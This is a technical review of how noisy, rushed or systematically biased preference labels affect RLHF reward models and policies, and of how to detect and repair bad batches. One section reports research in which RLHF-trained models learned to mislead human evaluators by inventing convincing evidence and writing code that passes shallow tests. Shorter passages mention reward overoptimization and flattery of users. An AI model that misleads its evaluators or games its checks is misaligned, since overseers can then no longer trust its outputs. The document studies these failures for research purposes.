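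The clean reward model served as the judge in this experiment. In the clean condition it scored its own choices, so no other reward model could beat it. It also had some errors and a slight bias toward length. The experiment therefore measures how far label noise moves selection away from the clean model's choices. The difference might have mattered more or less to people than the scores suggest.

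### Do errors on close pairs do more harm?

Wu also reversed 30% of the labels, choosing the pairs with the highest margins in the "easy" condition and those with the lowest in the "hard" condition. Reversing the hard pairs nearly destroyed both reward models' signal, while reversing the easy ones left it largely intact. DeBERTa ranked 40% of test pairs differently from the clean model in the hard condition and 23% in the easy one. Wu concludes that errors on ambiguous pairs are far more damaging, which would mean that developers should worry most about the labels that are hardest to check.

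In a simple example, reversing labels lowers their overall accuracy more when the pairs are clear than when they are close. Suppose 30% of pairs are close, and their labels favour the better response 55% of the time. Another 40% are intermediate, at 70%, and the remaining 30% are clear, at 90%. In total, 71.5% of labels favour the better response. Reversing the labels on all the close pairs lowers this to 68.5%. Reversing them on all the clear pairs lowers it to 47.5%, so slightly more than half of the labels would favour the worse response.

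The interpretation of this result depends heavily on how Wu selected the pairs, but Wu doesn't report which model produced the margins or whether they have a sign. If a margin is the score of the chosen response minus the score of the rejected one, the lowest margins are negative and belong to pairs whose labels contradict the scores. Reversing those labels would make them agree with the scores, so it should do little harm to a similar model. If the margins are absolute sizes, the arithmetic above applies. Neither reading predicts the reported result. A reversed sign would, because the "hard" group would then contain the pairs whose labels best matched the scores, but this explanation is only a guess. Until someone repeats the experiment and reports exactly how the pairs were selected, the result is poor evidence that mistakes on close pairs do the most harm.

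### Randomized labels are not reversed labels

A 25% noise rate means something quite different when researchers replace labels at random than when they reverse them. In *Beyond Binary Preferences*, Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained a reward model based on Llama-3.1-8B with labels that recorded the strength of each preference on a seven-point scale, from −3 (much worse) to +3 (much better). In their random-noise test, they replaced a share of the labels with levels drawn at random from the scale.

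Three of the seven levels agree with the direction of the original label, three reverse it and one is a tie. Replacing 25% of the labels therefore reverses about 11% of all labels and turns nearly 4% into ties. If each tie counts as half a reversal, this equals a flip rate of 12.5%. The table gives the equivalent flip rate for the other conditions and the accuracy on two public tests of reward models, where guessing would score about 50%.

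| Labels replaced | Equivalent flip rate | RewardBench | RM-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 84.3% | 65.4% |
| 25% | 12.5% | 80.4% | 65.5% |
| 50% | 25% | 75.7% | 62.9% |
| 75% | 37.5% | 72.2% | 59.7% |
| 100% | 50% | 53.2% | 45.2% |

With 25% of labels replaced, the RM-Bench score matched the clean baseline but the RewardBench score fell by 3.9 points, so the main text's claim that performance matches the baseline is only partly true. The fall may be partly luck, because RewardBench scores in the paper's other noise test varied between 80.8% and 84.6% in no consistent order, and the most heavily corrupted condition scored highest. With that much variation, single runs can't show whether a 12.5% flip rate does any harm. They do show a clear loss by 37.5%, which broadly agrees with Shen and colleagues' results.

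Afsharrad and colleagues call their other kind of noise "systematic". They moved labels one level up or down the scale with equal probability, so the moves cancel out over many labels. A move can turn a slight preference into a tie, but it never reverses a preference. The reward model still performed well when every label was subject to the shift. This is encouraging for developers whose annotators differ over what counts as "slightly better", but the result does not apply to annotators who consistently favour length or confidence.

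### Smaller margins and wrong rankings

Across these experiments, label noise hardly changes accuracy at rates that can halve the margin. These results are compatible because accuracy depends only on which response scores higher, while the margin also depends on how far apart the scores are. How much a smaller margin matters depends on how the developer uses the scores.

Suppose flips halved every score difference and changed nothing else. Best-of-N selection would pick exactly the same responses, because the highest score would still belong to the same one. In reinforcement learning, the policy would change less. With a penalty of weight β for moving away from the starting model π₀, the best possible policy is:

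π(y|x) ∝ π₀(y|x) × exp(r(x, y)/β)

Stiennon and colleagues used a penalty weight of 0.05. With that weight, a policy choosing between two responses that the starting model produces equally often would choose the better one 88% of the time if their scores differed by 0.1, and 73% of the time if they differed by 0.05. Halving the scores has the same effect as doubling the penalty. A developer can undo this by halving the penalty or by rescaling the scores to a standard spread.

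When labels are limited, flips also cause the reward model to rank some responses wrongly, and rescaling its scores can't fix that. Suppose the true score difference between two responses is 0.5 and the model estimates it with a standard error of 0.3. The model then ranks them wrongly about 5% of the time. With a 25% flip rate, the difference shrinks to about 0.25 but the standard error stays the same, so the risk of a wrong ranking rises to about 20%. Rescaling the scores to their old spread would enlarge the errors by the same factor. Four times as many labels would halve the standard error and bring the risk back to about 5%.

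Wrong labels shrink large score differences more than small ones, so a reward model can rank responses in the wrong order even with unlimited labels. Suppose responses A, B, C and D have true scores of 6, 5.9, 0 and 2.9, and 20% of labels are wrong. If annotators compare A only with C, the reward model learns that A is 1.4 better than C. If they compare B only with D, and D with C, it learns a difference of about 1.2 for each pair, which places B 2.4 above C. B therefore outranks A, although A is slightly better. Real datasets seldom compare responses in such a chain, but a reward model links different comparisons through what it learns about similar responses.

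Wu's results show both effects. The margin lost when 10% of labels were flipped is mostly shrinkage, which a developer can compensate for. The model also ranked a rising share of test pairs differently, which harms both best-of-N and reinforcement learning.

### Policies trained on noisy labels

*Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models* (Gao, Alon and Metzler, 2024) reports the most detailed test of trained policies. The researchers used direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the policy on the preference pairs without a separate reward model. DPO applies the same logistic formula to changes in the policy's own probabilities, so flipped labels shrink what the policy learns in the same way. The policies had 770 million parameters and were trained to summarize Reddit posts and to hold helpful conversations. In place of people, the researchers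 used a reward model with 11 billion parameters, both to supply the correct labels, which they then corrupted, and to judge how often the trained policy beat the starting model.

Below a flip rate of 30%, each extra 10 points of noise lowered the policy's win rate by less than 10 points. Above 40%, the same increase lowered it by 20 to 30 points. The paper's abstract mentions only the steep part of the curve, warning that 10 points of noise can lower the win rate by 30 points. Training still helped at 45% noise, where the policy won slightly more than half of its comparisons, and did harm only when the labels were completely random. The number of extra labels needed to offset flips explains the shape of the curve well. Raising the flip rate from 10% to 20% less than doubles the number of labels needed for close pairs, but raising it from 40% to 45% increases that number from 25 to 100 times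 what clean data would require.

Gao and colleagues also compared three kinds of error. The first reversed labels at random. The second reversed close pairs more often than clear ones, as the Bradley-Terry model predicts people would. The third added random error to the responses' scores before comparing them, which also affects mostly close pairs. At the same overall noise rate, all three did about equal harm. This counts against Wu's claim that errors on close pairs are far more damaging, but it doesn't support the claim that they are less damaging either.

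The kind of error did affect whether filtering the data helped. Keeping only the pairs with the clearest difference in score improved the policies when errors fell mainly on close pairs, even though this discarded more than half of the data. It didn't help against random flips, which are as common on clear pairs as on close ones, and the strictest filtering hurt in every case. These gains are probably larger than a developer could expect, because the researchers measured clarity with the same reward model that supplied the correct labels and judged the results. A stronger penalty for moving away from the starting model generally didn't help and sometimes made the results worse.

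*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) examines the damage at a later stage, when the reward model is used to select responses or train a policy. Overoptimization happens when a policy's score from the reward model keeps rising while its real quality falls, because the policy has found responses that the reward model overrates. The researchers trained small reward models on labels from a 7-billion-parameter reward model, with and without 25% of the labels reversed. They then used the small models for best-of-N selection with up to 12,500 responses, and for reinforcement learning with a 1.4-billion-parameter policy.

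The researchers compared single reward models with groups of five. With clean labels, using a group in best-of-N selection improved the final result by up to about 30%, as judged by the large reward model. With 25% of labels reversed, it improved the result by up to about 75%, so relying on a single reward model hurt results more when the labels were noisy. Averaging the five scores did not prevent overoptimization with noisy labels, but using the lowest score, or subtracting a penalty when the five disagreed, eliminated it.

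In reinforcement learning with noisy labels, a single reward model needed a penalty weight of 0.2 to stop overoptimization, which noticeably reduced the policy's quality. The two cautious ways of combining five models needed a weight of only 0.01, with almost no loss of quality. When the models' scores were averaged instead, the best final result came with a weight of 0.01 for clean labels and 0.1 for noisy ones. This suggests that ranking errors were the larger problem there, because if noise had only shrunk the scores, a weaker penalty would have worked better. For the other methods, though, the best weight was 0.01 in both conditions.

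The size and kind of noise in these experiments limit how far the results apply to ordinary projects. Coste and colleagues chose a flip rate of 25% because human annotators disagree about 25% of the time. But under the independent-error model, 25% disagreement implies a flip rate of about 15%. A flip rate of 25% would match the agreement rate in HH-RLHF but is higher than most other agreement rates imply. Their five reward models also learned from identical labels and differed only in their random starting points and the order of the data. The models' scores can differ on responses that the labels left uncertain, but if the annotators all favoured longer responses, all five models would probably score longer responses higher.

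Wu cites two more recent mathematical results. A 2025 proof by El Mansouri, Seddik and Lahlou shows that corrupted rewards weaken the training signal in GRPO, a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm, and lead to a strictly worse policy. A 2026 analysis by Shapira, Benadé and Procaccia shows that RLHF can amplify flattery of the user when annotators are biased towards it. The second result concerns systematic error, which none of the flipping experiments covers. The best practical example of such error is still the copying in the 2019 summarization project, which may have begun with a shortcut that annotators shared.

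## What does a weekly deadline do to label quality?

A short deadline can lower label quality in several ways, but the evidence doesn't show by how much, because none of the studies below changes the deadline while keeping the annotators, instructions and pairs the same. The best-documented failure is OpenAI's 2019 project, which needed labels continuously while the policy trained. Its researchers blamed their disappointing summaries on poor data, made worse by fast collection. Later experiments suggest that a little time pressure may do no harm, but that giving annotators too little time to read does a lot of harm.

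### Fast collection in the 2019 project

Ziegler and colleagues wanted annotators to judge the policy's newest responses, and their schedule demanded most of the labels early. If N₀ is the number of labels available before training and N is the total, the number they required after a fraction t of training was:

L(t) = N₀ + (N − N₀)[1 − (1 − t)²]

Annotators had to supply 19% of the remaining labels in the first tenth of training and 1% in the last tenth. Demand was therefore highest at the start, when Scale AI had probably seen the least of each freelancer's work.

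Scale's quality checks often finished too late for the team to correct labels before the policy learned from them. By the time the company identified a poor annotator, some of that person's labels might already have trained the reward model. Declines in overall quality often became apparent only after a training run had ended, sometimes well after.

Such checks can miss problems, as the policy's copying of whole sentences shows. Annotators can spot a copied sentence quickly, and when the researchers checked 30 summaries of each kind, the copying policies were accurate on 26 Reddit posts and 29 news articles. A model trained on human-written summaries paraphrased more and was accurate on 8 and 19. Annotators who mainly looked for copying could therefore work fast and still judge accuracy correctly, but easily overlook whether a summary covered the main point.

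The annotators also preferred copied text that the trained policy hadn't produced. They preferred the first three sentences to a human-written summary for 97% of Reddit posts and 89% of news articles, and slightly preferred those sentences to the trained policy's summaries. So the policy's copying can't be explained only by reinforcement learning arriving at an easy way to be accurate.

The news result is weak evidence of haste, however. A year later, Stiennon and colleagues had closer contact with their annotators, who also preferred the opening sentences of news articles to the human-written summaries. The researchers checked this by hand and mostly agreed with the annotators. But simple copying did poorly on Reddit posts in the 2020 evaluations. This reversal is better evidence that the 2019 annotators had used the wrong criterion, although the 2020 team had also filtered the posts and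 summaries, which may explain part of the change.

Ziegler and colleagues concluded that data quality was the limiting factor in their experiments and that online collection had made it worse. Their comparison of online and offline collection can't test the second claim, because they had expected to need online collection and so asked Scale for the same fast turnaround in the offline experiments. The comparison shows the effect of labeling newer responses, not of giving annotators and checkers more time.

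An unrelated software fault in the same project shows the harm of noticing problems late. A code change reversed the sign of both the reward and the penalty for drifting from the starting model. The policy still wrote fluent text but learned to produce sexually explicit material, which annotators had rated worst. The researchers were asleep during training and discovered the fault only after the run had finished. They suggested giving annotators an equivalent of the Andon cord in Toyota's factories, which any worker can pull to stop the production line.

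### The move to batches

The team proposed collecting labels in batches as a remedy. A batch can take much longer to come back, which gives the labeling company more time to check it, and the researchers could work on the reward model separately when something went wrong. They cited a 2016 dialogue study by Li and colleagues in which online and batched training performed similarly in simulation, so they had some reason to expect little loss from waiting.

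Stiennon and colleagues adopted batches and supervised their annotators much more closely. On Reddit summaries, the kappa between annotators and researchers rose from 0.17 in the 2019 project to 0.54 in the 2020 one, while the kappa between researchers barely changed, from 0.48 to 0.46. This suggests that annotators had come much closer to the researchers' criteria, because an easier task should have raised agreement among the researchers too.

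This can't be attributed to slower collection alone. The 2020 team also supervised annotators more closely, dismissed the weakest annotators, built its own labeling website and asked people to choose between two summaries instead of four. The models were larger and had already been trained on human-written summaries. Any of these changes could have affected agreement.

Some of them need time, though, because an annotator can't learn from a disagreement if the next few hundred labels are due before anyone has discussed it. The longer deadline may have helped mainly by making supervision possible. If so, a developer who moved to batches but spent the extra time collecting more labels would gain little. Testing this would require at least two groups with the same training and supervision, one on a short deadline and one on a long one.

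### Less time for each comparison

The most direct way a deadline can produce wrong labels is by shortening the time annotators spend looking at each pair. Lim, Larson and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Fair Pay and Equal Work*, tested time limits on a simpler task. They recruited 30 people through Prolific and randomly assigned each to see photographs of dogs for 0.1, 1 or 2.5 seconds. Participants then chose one of ten breeds, with no time limit for answering. All had passed an untimed test that required at least 27 correct answers out of 30.

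Extra viewing time made less difference as the limit grew. Combining several people's answers still gave good labels and helped identify images that needed a longer look. Participants performed consistently throughout the task and preferred the shorter limits. Random assignment makes this study better evidence about time than most studies of annotators. However, each group had only ten people, and recognizing a dog takes much less time than comparing two long responses.

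Reading may follow a similar pattern up to a point. Lim and colleagues cite research by Walczyk and colleagues in which students understood texts better under mild time pressure but worse under severe pressure. For preference labels, the pressure is severe when annotators no longer have time to read both responses, if not sooner. At 240 words a minute, reading a 50-word prompt and two 250-word responses takes about 2.3 minutes. A quota of 20 comparisons an hour then leaves about 40 seconds to decide, while 30 an hour doesn't leave enough time to read.

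People who choose to work faster aren't always less accurate. In *Much Ado About Time* (2016), annotators who spent longer labeling videos found slightly more of the things they were looking for (a correlation of 0.227), but their time had almost no relationship with how many of their positive answers were right (0.036). *Time-Sensitive Bayesian Information Aggregation for Crowdsourcing Systems* (2015) compared completion times with accuracy when people matched names to database entries. Slower workers did better on some items and worse on others, and time made no difference on the rest.

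Such correlations can't show what would happen if a manager made everyone work faster. A skilled annotator may finish quickly because the answer is obvious, and a confused one may take a long time and still get it wrong. Both patterns would hide any drop in accuracy when a quota makes the same person work faster. An annotator's complaint about having no time to read wouldn't measure how many labels were wrong, but it could help a developer decide where to look for errors.

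Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora*, studied three students, all native speakers of Setswana, who labeled the sentiment of 3,565 tweets. After a training set, the students labeled seven batches of 500. Their agreement (kappa) fell from 0.92 in the first batch to 0.60 in the last. The typical time between one annotator's labels fell from about 20 seconds in training to under 9 seconds by the sixth batch.

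Speed doesn't seem to explain the fall in agreement, because the timing doesn't fit. The students sped up most between the first and second batches, when agreement held steady. Agreement fell most between the fourth and fifth, from 0.82 to 0.64, after their speed had levelled off. They also spent about as long on tweets they disagreed about as on tweets they agreed about.

Agreement was much more closely related to the time between the students' labels for the same tweet. Kappa was 0.98 when all three students labeled a tweet within one minute of each other, but 0.65 when more than a day separated the first and last labels. The fifth batch coincided with university tests and assignment deadlines, and the last batch took a month. Abdulmumin and colleagues suggest that academic pressure led the students to spread their work out.

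That doesn't show that labeling at the same time improves labels. The early batches had both smaller gaps and higher agreement, so fatigue or drifting criteria could explain part of the pattern. Students who reach the same tweet within a minute may also be working together, and even a little conversation would make their labels less independent. Requiring everyone to label at the same time might raise kappa without making the labels more accurate.

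The students also gave longer runs of identical labels as the project went on, which can be a sign of inattention. The average run grew from 1.4–1.5 labels in training to 1.7–1.9 in the last two batches. But labels drawn at random in the dataset's overall proportions would produce runs of about 1.6, so a modest change in the mix of tweets could explain much of the increase.

### The same three minutes, before and after training

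In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) gave people limited time to judge language models' responses. In one task, 35 evaluators had three minutes to decide which of two answers to a question about a long passage was correct. They could see the passage and a model's argument for one of the answers. In the other task, ten students had ten minutes to decide whether a program worked, and could write and run tests.

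The researchers compared the same models before and after reinforcement learning. They used two reward models for the reading task. One was trained on judgments by people who evaluated such arguments without a time limit, and the other on votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare chatbots. For programming, the reward depended only on whether a program passed two easy tests.

| Task and source of reward | Evaluators' errors before | Errors after | Wrong responses accepted before | Wrong responses accepted after |
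|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, untimed judgments | 42.9% | 58.5% | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena votes | 40.8% | 48.2% | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, two easy tests | 31.3% | 45.7% | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The models' actual accuracy barely improved, and evaluators became worse at judging them despite putting in as much effort. Evaluators used the full three minutes on the reading task both before and after training, and they spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model (558 seconds on average, up from 540). The trained models had learned to invent more convincing evidence and to write programs that passed the simple tests people tended to try. As with copying in the 2019 project, a quick check stopped being reliable once the policy's responses had adapted to it.

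Wen and colleagues never varied the time limit, so their results can't show how many errors it caused. The limit was tight for the reading task, where passages averaged about 5,000 tokens. That is very roughly 3,750 words, or around 16 minutes of reading at 240 words a minute. The trusted answers came from people without a time limit, but each answer combined the judgments of three to five people, so comparing them with one hurried evaluator's answers doesn't isolate the effect of time either.

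Giving annotators more time might not prevent the problem either. The policy whose reward model learned from untimed judgments also became more misleading, and evaluators' errors rose more than they did with the Chatbot Arena reward. Both policies were small models by current standards, and the evaluators judged whether answers were correct, not which response they preferred. Even so, the time annotators needed per comparison in the first round may not be enough in the fifth.

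### Hiring, checking and correcting before the next batch

A developer can also meet a deadline by hiring more people. If each comparison takes ten minutes, ten annotators can produce 2,400 labels in a 40-hour week, so a batch of 6,000 needs 25 annotators. Suppose the ten experienced annotators have a flip rate of 15% and the 15 new ones, who have had little training, have a flip rate of 25%. The flip rate for the whole batch is then 21%.

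If the labeling errors are random, the larger batch is still better. By the formula for flipped labels, it carries about 1.7 times as much information about close pairs as the experienced group could provide alone. This advantage can disappear if the new annotators misunderstand the instructions in the same way. Inexperience does seem to matter, since *Much Ado About Time* found that annotators improved as they became familiar with the task. A developer in a hurry might also be tempted to lower the agreement level required of recruits.

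Deadlines can also arrive before quality checks finish, even when annotators work carefully. At ten minutes per comparison, with one gold question in every 20 items, even a test that stops as soon as the evidence is clear takes about 90 hours of work to identify a poor annotator. That is more than two full-time weeks, so a developer on a weekly schedule would have trained on two batches of that person's labels before the test finished.

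A team may find bad labels before the deadline and still not have time to replace them. If checks on a 6,000-label batch flag 10% of it on the last day, relabeling those 600 pairs takes 100 hours. The developer must delay the round, leave the pairs out or train on labels it has reason to distrust. The BEAVERTAILS project rejected every batch it inspected for two weeks and had time to wait for better labels. A team committed to updating its policy every week would have missed two rounds by waiting that long.

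Stiennon and colleagues found that labels given with low confidence helped their reward model less than confident ones, but that including them still worked better than leaving them out. This supports keeping honest judgments about difficult pairs when there is no time for a second opinion.

### Pairs that become harder to judge

Label quality can appear to fall from week to week even when nobody is rushing. *Llama 2* (2023) reports that Meta collected preference labels in weekly batches and sampled responses from newer versions of the model as it improved. Annotators chose between two responses and rated their choice as "significantly better", "better", "slightly better", or "negligibly better or unsure". Over 14 batches, the share rated "negligibly better or unsure" rose sharply, while the share rated "significantly better" fell. The researchers explain that annotators increasingly had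 to choose between two equally good responses.

Close pairs lower both agreement between people and the measured accuracy of a reward model. Meta's reward model for helpfulness matched the annotators' choice in 80.7% of pairs where they had rated one response significantly better, 67.5% where they had rated it better, 60.9% where they had rated it slightly better and 54.7% of the rest. Suppose, hypothetically, that the shares of these four categories changed from 30%, 30%, 25% and 15% in an early batch to 10%, 25%, 30% and 35% in a later one. At Meta's accuracy figures, overall accuracy would fall from about 68% to 62%, even if everyone worked as carefully as before.

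Better responses may not be the only reason for the change in ratings. Meta asked annotators to start with simple prompts and move to more complex ones, which could have made the responses harder to compare. The batches grew from about 5,600 comparisons to almost 250,000, so Meta may have added many annotators for the later ones who used the rating scale differently.

A deadline can still make this problem worse. The average response in Meta's data grew from 159 tokens in the first batch to 259 in the last. If annotators had the same time for every comparison, they would have spent more of it reading and had less time to think, even as the pairs became closer. Repeating some early pairs in every batch would help to separate the effects of haste from those of harder comparisons.

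### Fewer careful labels or more quick ones?

Slower labeling leaves a developer with fewer labels by the deadline. If noise flips each label at random with probability ε, a label on a close pair carries (1 − 2ε)² as much information as a perfect one. Cutting the flip rate from 20% to 10% raises this from 0.36 to 0.64, a factor of about 1.8. A slower method that achieves this cut gives more information per week if each label takes less than about 1.8 times as long.

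Suppose an annotator takes ten minutes per comparison and has a flip rate of 20%. In 40 hours, they produce 240 labels, worth about 86 perfect ones. If taking 15 minutes halves the flip rate, they produce 160 labels, worth about 102 perfect ones. But if halving the flip rate takes 20 minutes, their labels are worth only about 77 perfect ones, and the developer would be better off with the faster labels.

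The break-even point depends on how noisy the labels are to begin with:

| Flip rate with quick labeling | Flip rate with careful labeling | Careful labeling pays if each label takes less than |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 20% | 2.3 times as long |
| 25% | 15% | 2.0 times as long |
| 20% | 10% | 1.8 times as long |
| 20% | 15% | 1.4 times as long |
| 10% | 5% | 1.3 times as long |

A team with a flip rate of 10% can therefore justify spending much less extra time for the same proportional improvement than a team with a flip rate of 20%.

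These figures apply to pairs with nearly equal responses. For measuring a clear margin of 3, cutting flips from 20% to 10% is worthwhile if labeling takes no more than about 2.6 times as long. But quick labeling covers more prompts, which may teach the reward model about situations that the smaller set leaves out, and the formula doesn't include this benefit.

The developer also needs to know how much accuracy improves with extra time, which the studies of time limits don't show for preference labels. A team could estimate this by randomly assigning some pairs to a quick condition and others to a slow one, then comparing both sets of labels with answers from trusted people. Letting annotators choose their own speed wouldn't work as well, because they would probably finish the easy pairs faster.

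### Three labels on one pair or one label on three pairs?

The same formula helps to decide whether to collect several labels for each pair. Stiennon and colleagues' 72% agreement rate implied that annotators were right about 83% of the time. If their errors are independent, a single label carries (1 − 2 × 0.17)², or about 0.44, as much information as a perfect one. A majority of three is right about 92% of the time and carries about 0.72 as much, but it uses three labels, so each contributes only 0.24. Labeling different pairs once each therefore yields about 1.8 times as much information per label.

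A developer who can collect 3,000 labels could get one on each of 3,000 pairs, which would be worth about 1,300 perfect labels. Collecting three on each of 1,000 pairs and taking the majority vote would be worth only about 720. Under these assumptions, single labels are worth more than voting at every level of accuracy above chance, from about 1.3 times as much when annotators are barely better than guessing to 3 times as much when they never make mistakes.

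The developer can use fewer labels by requesting a third only when the first two disagree, which would happen on 28% of pairs here. This gives the same majority with about 2.3 labels per pair and reduces the advantage of single labels to about 1.4 times. But the developer has to wait for the first two answers before requesting the third, so this saving is hardest to achieve on a short deadline.

The arithmetic supports Stiennon and colleagues' decision to collect mostly single labels, even though voting had raised agreement with researchers. This reasoning applies to training data, where errors on different pairs can cancel out. A team that needs reliable answers on particular pairs, such as gold questions or a test set, can have good reason to pay for several labels for each.

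### When quick annotators make the same mistake

Both calculations assume that more labels bring the reward model closer to the truth, so neither accounts for systematic error. If hurried annotators mostly choose the longer response even when it is worse, neither voting nor spreading single labels over more pairs will correct that bias.

Extra time might remove such a shortcut. If annotators usually choose the shorter response when they read both carefully, almost any delay is worthwhile. But extra time can remove accidental clicks while leaving the shortcut in place. For example, if annotators intend to choose the longer response 60% of the time, cutting random flips from 20% to 10% raises the share of labels favoring it from 56% to 58%. The labels become more consistent, and the reward model learns the wrong preference more easily.

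A developer comparing quick and slow labeling therefore needs to check which responses win under each, as well as how often annotators agree. If the quick labels favour longer, more confident or more heavily copied responses than the slow labels do on the same pairs, rushed annotators are probably using a different criterion, and the break-even times no longer apply.

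## Do bad labels carry over to later rounds, and can they be repaired?

Bad labels can affect later rounds in two ways. Developers usually add each new batch to the old ones, so a bad batch stays in the training data until someone removes it. Bad labels can also make the reward model faulty, which affects the policy that generates the responses annotators judge next. Developers can repair much of the damage if they know which labels to suspect. But automatic methods for finding wrong labels also flag many correct ones, and researchers have tested most corrections on errors they added to the data themselves.

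### How one bad batch affects later rounds

Suppose a developer receives batches of 6,000 labels, all with a flip rate of 10% except for one bad batch at 40%. If the bad batch is one of two, the pooled flip rate is 25%. After fourteen batches, it is only about 12%:

(0.40 + 13 × 0.10) / 14 ≈ 0.121

The formula for flipped labels implies that the whole dataset then carries about 10% less information about close pairs than it would if every batch had a 10% flip rate. A developer who looked only at the pooled rate might conclude that the problem had gone away on its own.

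That would be roughly true if every batch covered the same kind of response. But the policy changes between rounds, so the newest batch may hold the only labels on the newest policy's responses. If the newest batch is the bad one, its 6,000 labels carry as much information about close pairs as 240 perfect labels, instead of 3,840. The older batches help only where what the reward model learned from them still applies to the new responses. The reward model is then least reliable on the responses it is about to score most often.

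A faulty reward model can also keep later rounds from collecting the labels needed to correct it. Suppose hurried annotators lead a reward model to score long responses 0.3 higher than short ones, although the short ones are better. If the starting model wrote both equally often and the penalty weight is 0.05, the best policy under this reward writes long responses about 400 times as often as short ones. Half of the pairs in the first batch compared a long response with a short one, but only about 30 of 6,000 would in the next batch. Even if careful annotators favoured the short response in all 30, their labels would be added to about 3,000 older ones that favour long responses overall.

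The example is exaggerated, because real responses vary gradually in length and annotators may start to penalize a flaw once it becomes extreme. A developer can also preserve the contrast by pairing some new responses with ones written by older policies or by people.

Researchers have measured what flipped labels do to one reward model and to a policy trained once. None of these experiments corrupts one batch and follows the effects through several rounds of new responses and labels, so we can only infer how quickly the damage grows or fades. The 2019 summarization project showed that a policy can move almost entirely towards copying while annotators are still labeling its newest responses. But those annotators preferred the copied summaries, so the project doesn't show what careful annotators would have corrected.

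### Checks across rounds

In most batches, Stiennon and colleagues repeated a comparison between human-written summaries and the starting model's. This can reveal drift in the labeling criteria, but slow drift takes many batches to detect. With 400 such comparisons per batch, random variation would hide a drift of one percentage point between two batches. If the drift continued at that rate, fitting a straight line to the results would detect it slightly more than half the time after seven batches and about 95% of the time after ten, which would take more than two months on a weekly schedule.

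To check labels on the newest responses, the developer needs a trusted test set from each batch. Researchers can build one by labeling a random sample of pairs without seeing the annotators' choices. A small sample is enough to detect a very bad batch. Suppose the researchers are right 83% of the time and make independent mistakes. They would agree with about 76% of the labels in a batch where 10% are flipped, and 57% in a batch where 40% are flipped. Telling these batches apart takes about 32 pairs, given a 5% false-alarm rate and an 80% chance of catching the bad batch. Distinguishing a 20% flip rate from 10% takes about 270 pairs.

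Held-out labels from the same annotators can't replace this test set, because they contain the same systematic errors. If hurried annotators choose the longer response 57% of the time, a reward model that always ranks the longer response higher is 57% accurate on their held-out labels, and one that always ranks the shorter response higher is 43% accurate. If careful annotators choose the shorter response 62% of the time, the models' order reverses on their labels, with the first model 38% accurate and the second 62% accurate.

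To act on a failed check, a developer has to know where each label came from. The record for each label should include the annotator and date, and preferably the version of the policy, instructions and labeling website. If only one person's accuracy falls, the developer can concentrate on that person's work. If everyone's falls on the same day, the cause is more likely to be a software fault or a change in the instructions.

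### Quarantine, relabeling and retraining

The developer should first quarantine the suspect labels, keeping them out of training without deleting them. The records show which other labels might share the fault and which reward models and policies have already learned from it. Retraining the reward model doesn't repair a policy trained with the old one, so the developer also has to retrain the policy from a version that predates the fault.

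Later labels can be correct even if a faulty policy wrote the responses. For example, if annotators correctly judged that one overlong answer was better than another, that comparison is still valid. These labels may be less useful after the developer restores an older policy, because that policy will write different responses.

Whether to retrain without the bad batch depends on how bad it is and whether other labels cover the same responses. In the fourteen-batch example, the full dataset carries as much information about close pairs as about 48,200 perfect labels. Removing the batch with a 40% flip rate raises this to about 49,900, because the remaining labels are less noisy on average. The break-even flip rate is about 30%. Below that, keeping the batch is better, even if training gives all labels equal weight. The calculation assumes random flips and interchangeable pairs, so it doesn't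 justify keeping a batch with a 25% error rate if those errors all favour long responses, or deleting the only labels on a new kind of response.

The developer can also relabel part of the batch, starting with the labels that look most doubtful. In *Learning Where It Matters*, Cho, Kim and Kim (2026) offer evidence of how well one automatic method, GAPO, finds them. GAPO is a variant of DPO that gives less weight to fragile pairs. At each update, it shifts the policy's parameters slightly in the direction that most reduces the average margin in a small group of pairs, then gives each pair less weight the further its margin falls.

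Cho and colleagues reversed 20% of the labels at random and tracked 2,000 pairs during training. After one pass through the data, 30.1% of the pairs in the lowest-weighted fifth had reversed labels, compared with 16.9% in the highest-weighted fifth. The method therefore finds reversed labels more often than chance, but about 70% of the labels it weighted lowest had not been reversed.

The table applies that result to 10,000 labels with a 20% flip rate, assuming a 10% flip rate for the people who check or add labels. It shows how many perfect labels would carry the same information about close pairs.

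| What the developer does | Labels used | Flip rate | Equivalent perfect labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps everything | 10,000 | 20% | 3,600 |
| Deletes the most suspect fifth | 8,000 | 17.5% | about 3,390 |
| Relabels a random fifth | 10,000 | 18% | about 4,100 |
| Relabels the most suspect fifth | 10,000 | 16% | about 4,630 |
| Keeps everything and labels 2,000 new pairs | 12,000 | 18.3% | about 4,810 |

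Deleting the suspect labels makes the dataset slightly worse. Relabeling them gains about twice as much information as relabeling a random fifth of the dataset, but labeling new pairs gains slightly more. If the original flip rate were 40%, the 2,000 new labels alone would be worth 1,280 perfect labels, while the old and new labels combined would be worth only 1,080.

Relabeling has a clearer advantage over adding new labels when the errors are systematic, because it removes the wrong pattern instead of only diluting it. If some annotators favoured longer responses, for instance, the developer can relabel the pairs they judged in which the two responses differ most in length. The new annotators should not see the old labels.

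### A loss that corrects for random flips

Developers can also leave wrong labels in the data and change the training formula to allow for them. Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, propose this loss:

L_robust = [(1 − ε) L(recorded) − ε L(reversed)] / (1 − 2ε)

L(recorded) is the ordinary DPO loss for the choice in the dataset, and L(reversed) is what the loss would be if the other response had won. At a flip rate of 20%, the formula becomes:

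L_robust = 1.33 L(recorded) − 0.33 L(reversed)

Suppose the policy currently favours the better response by a margin of 0.8. The ordinary loss is 0.37 if the label is correct and 1.17 if it is wrong. The robust loss is about 0.10 for a correct label and 1.44 for a wrong one. Since 80% of the labels are correct, the robust loss averages 0.8 × 0.10 + 0.2 × 1.44, or about 0.37, which equals the ordinary loss with no wrong labels. Without the correction, the average would be 0.53.

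The formula corrects the average but can't recover the information the flips destroyed. Chowdhury and colleagues prove an upper limit on the policy's error that grows in proportion to 1/(1 − 2ε) and shrinks with the square root of the number of labels. Keeping the same limit therefore takes 1/(1 − 2ε)² times as many labels, the same factor as for close pairs.

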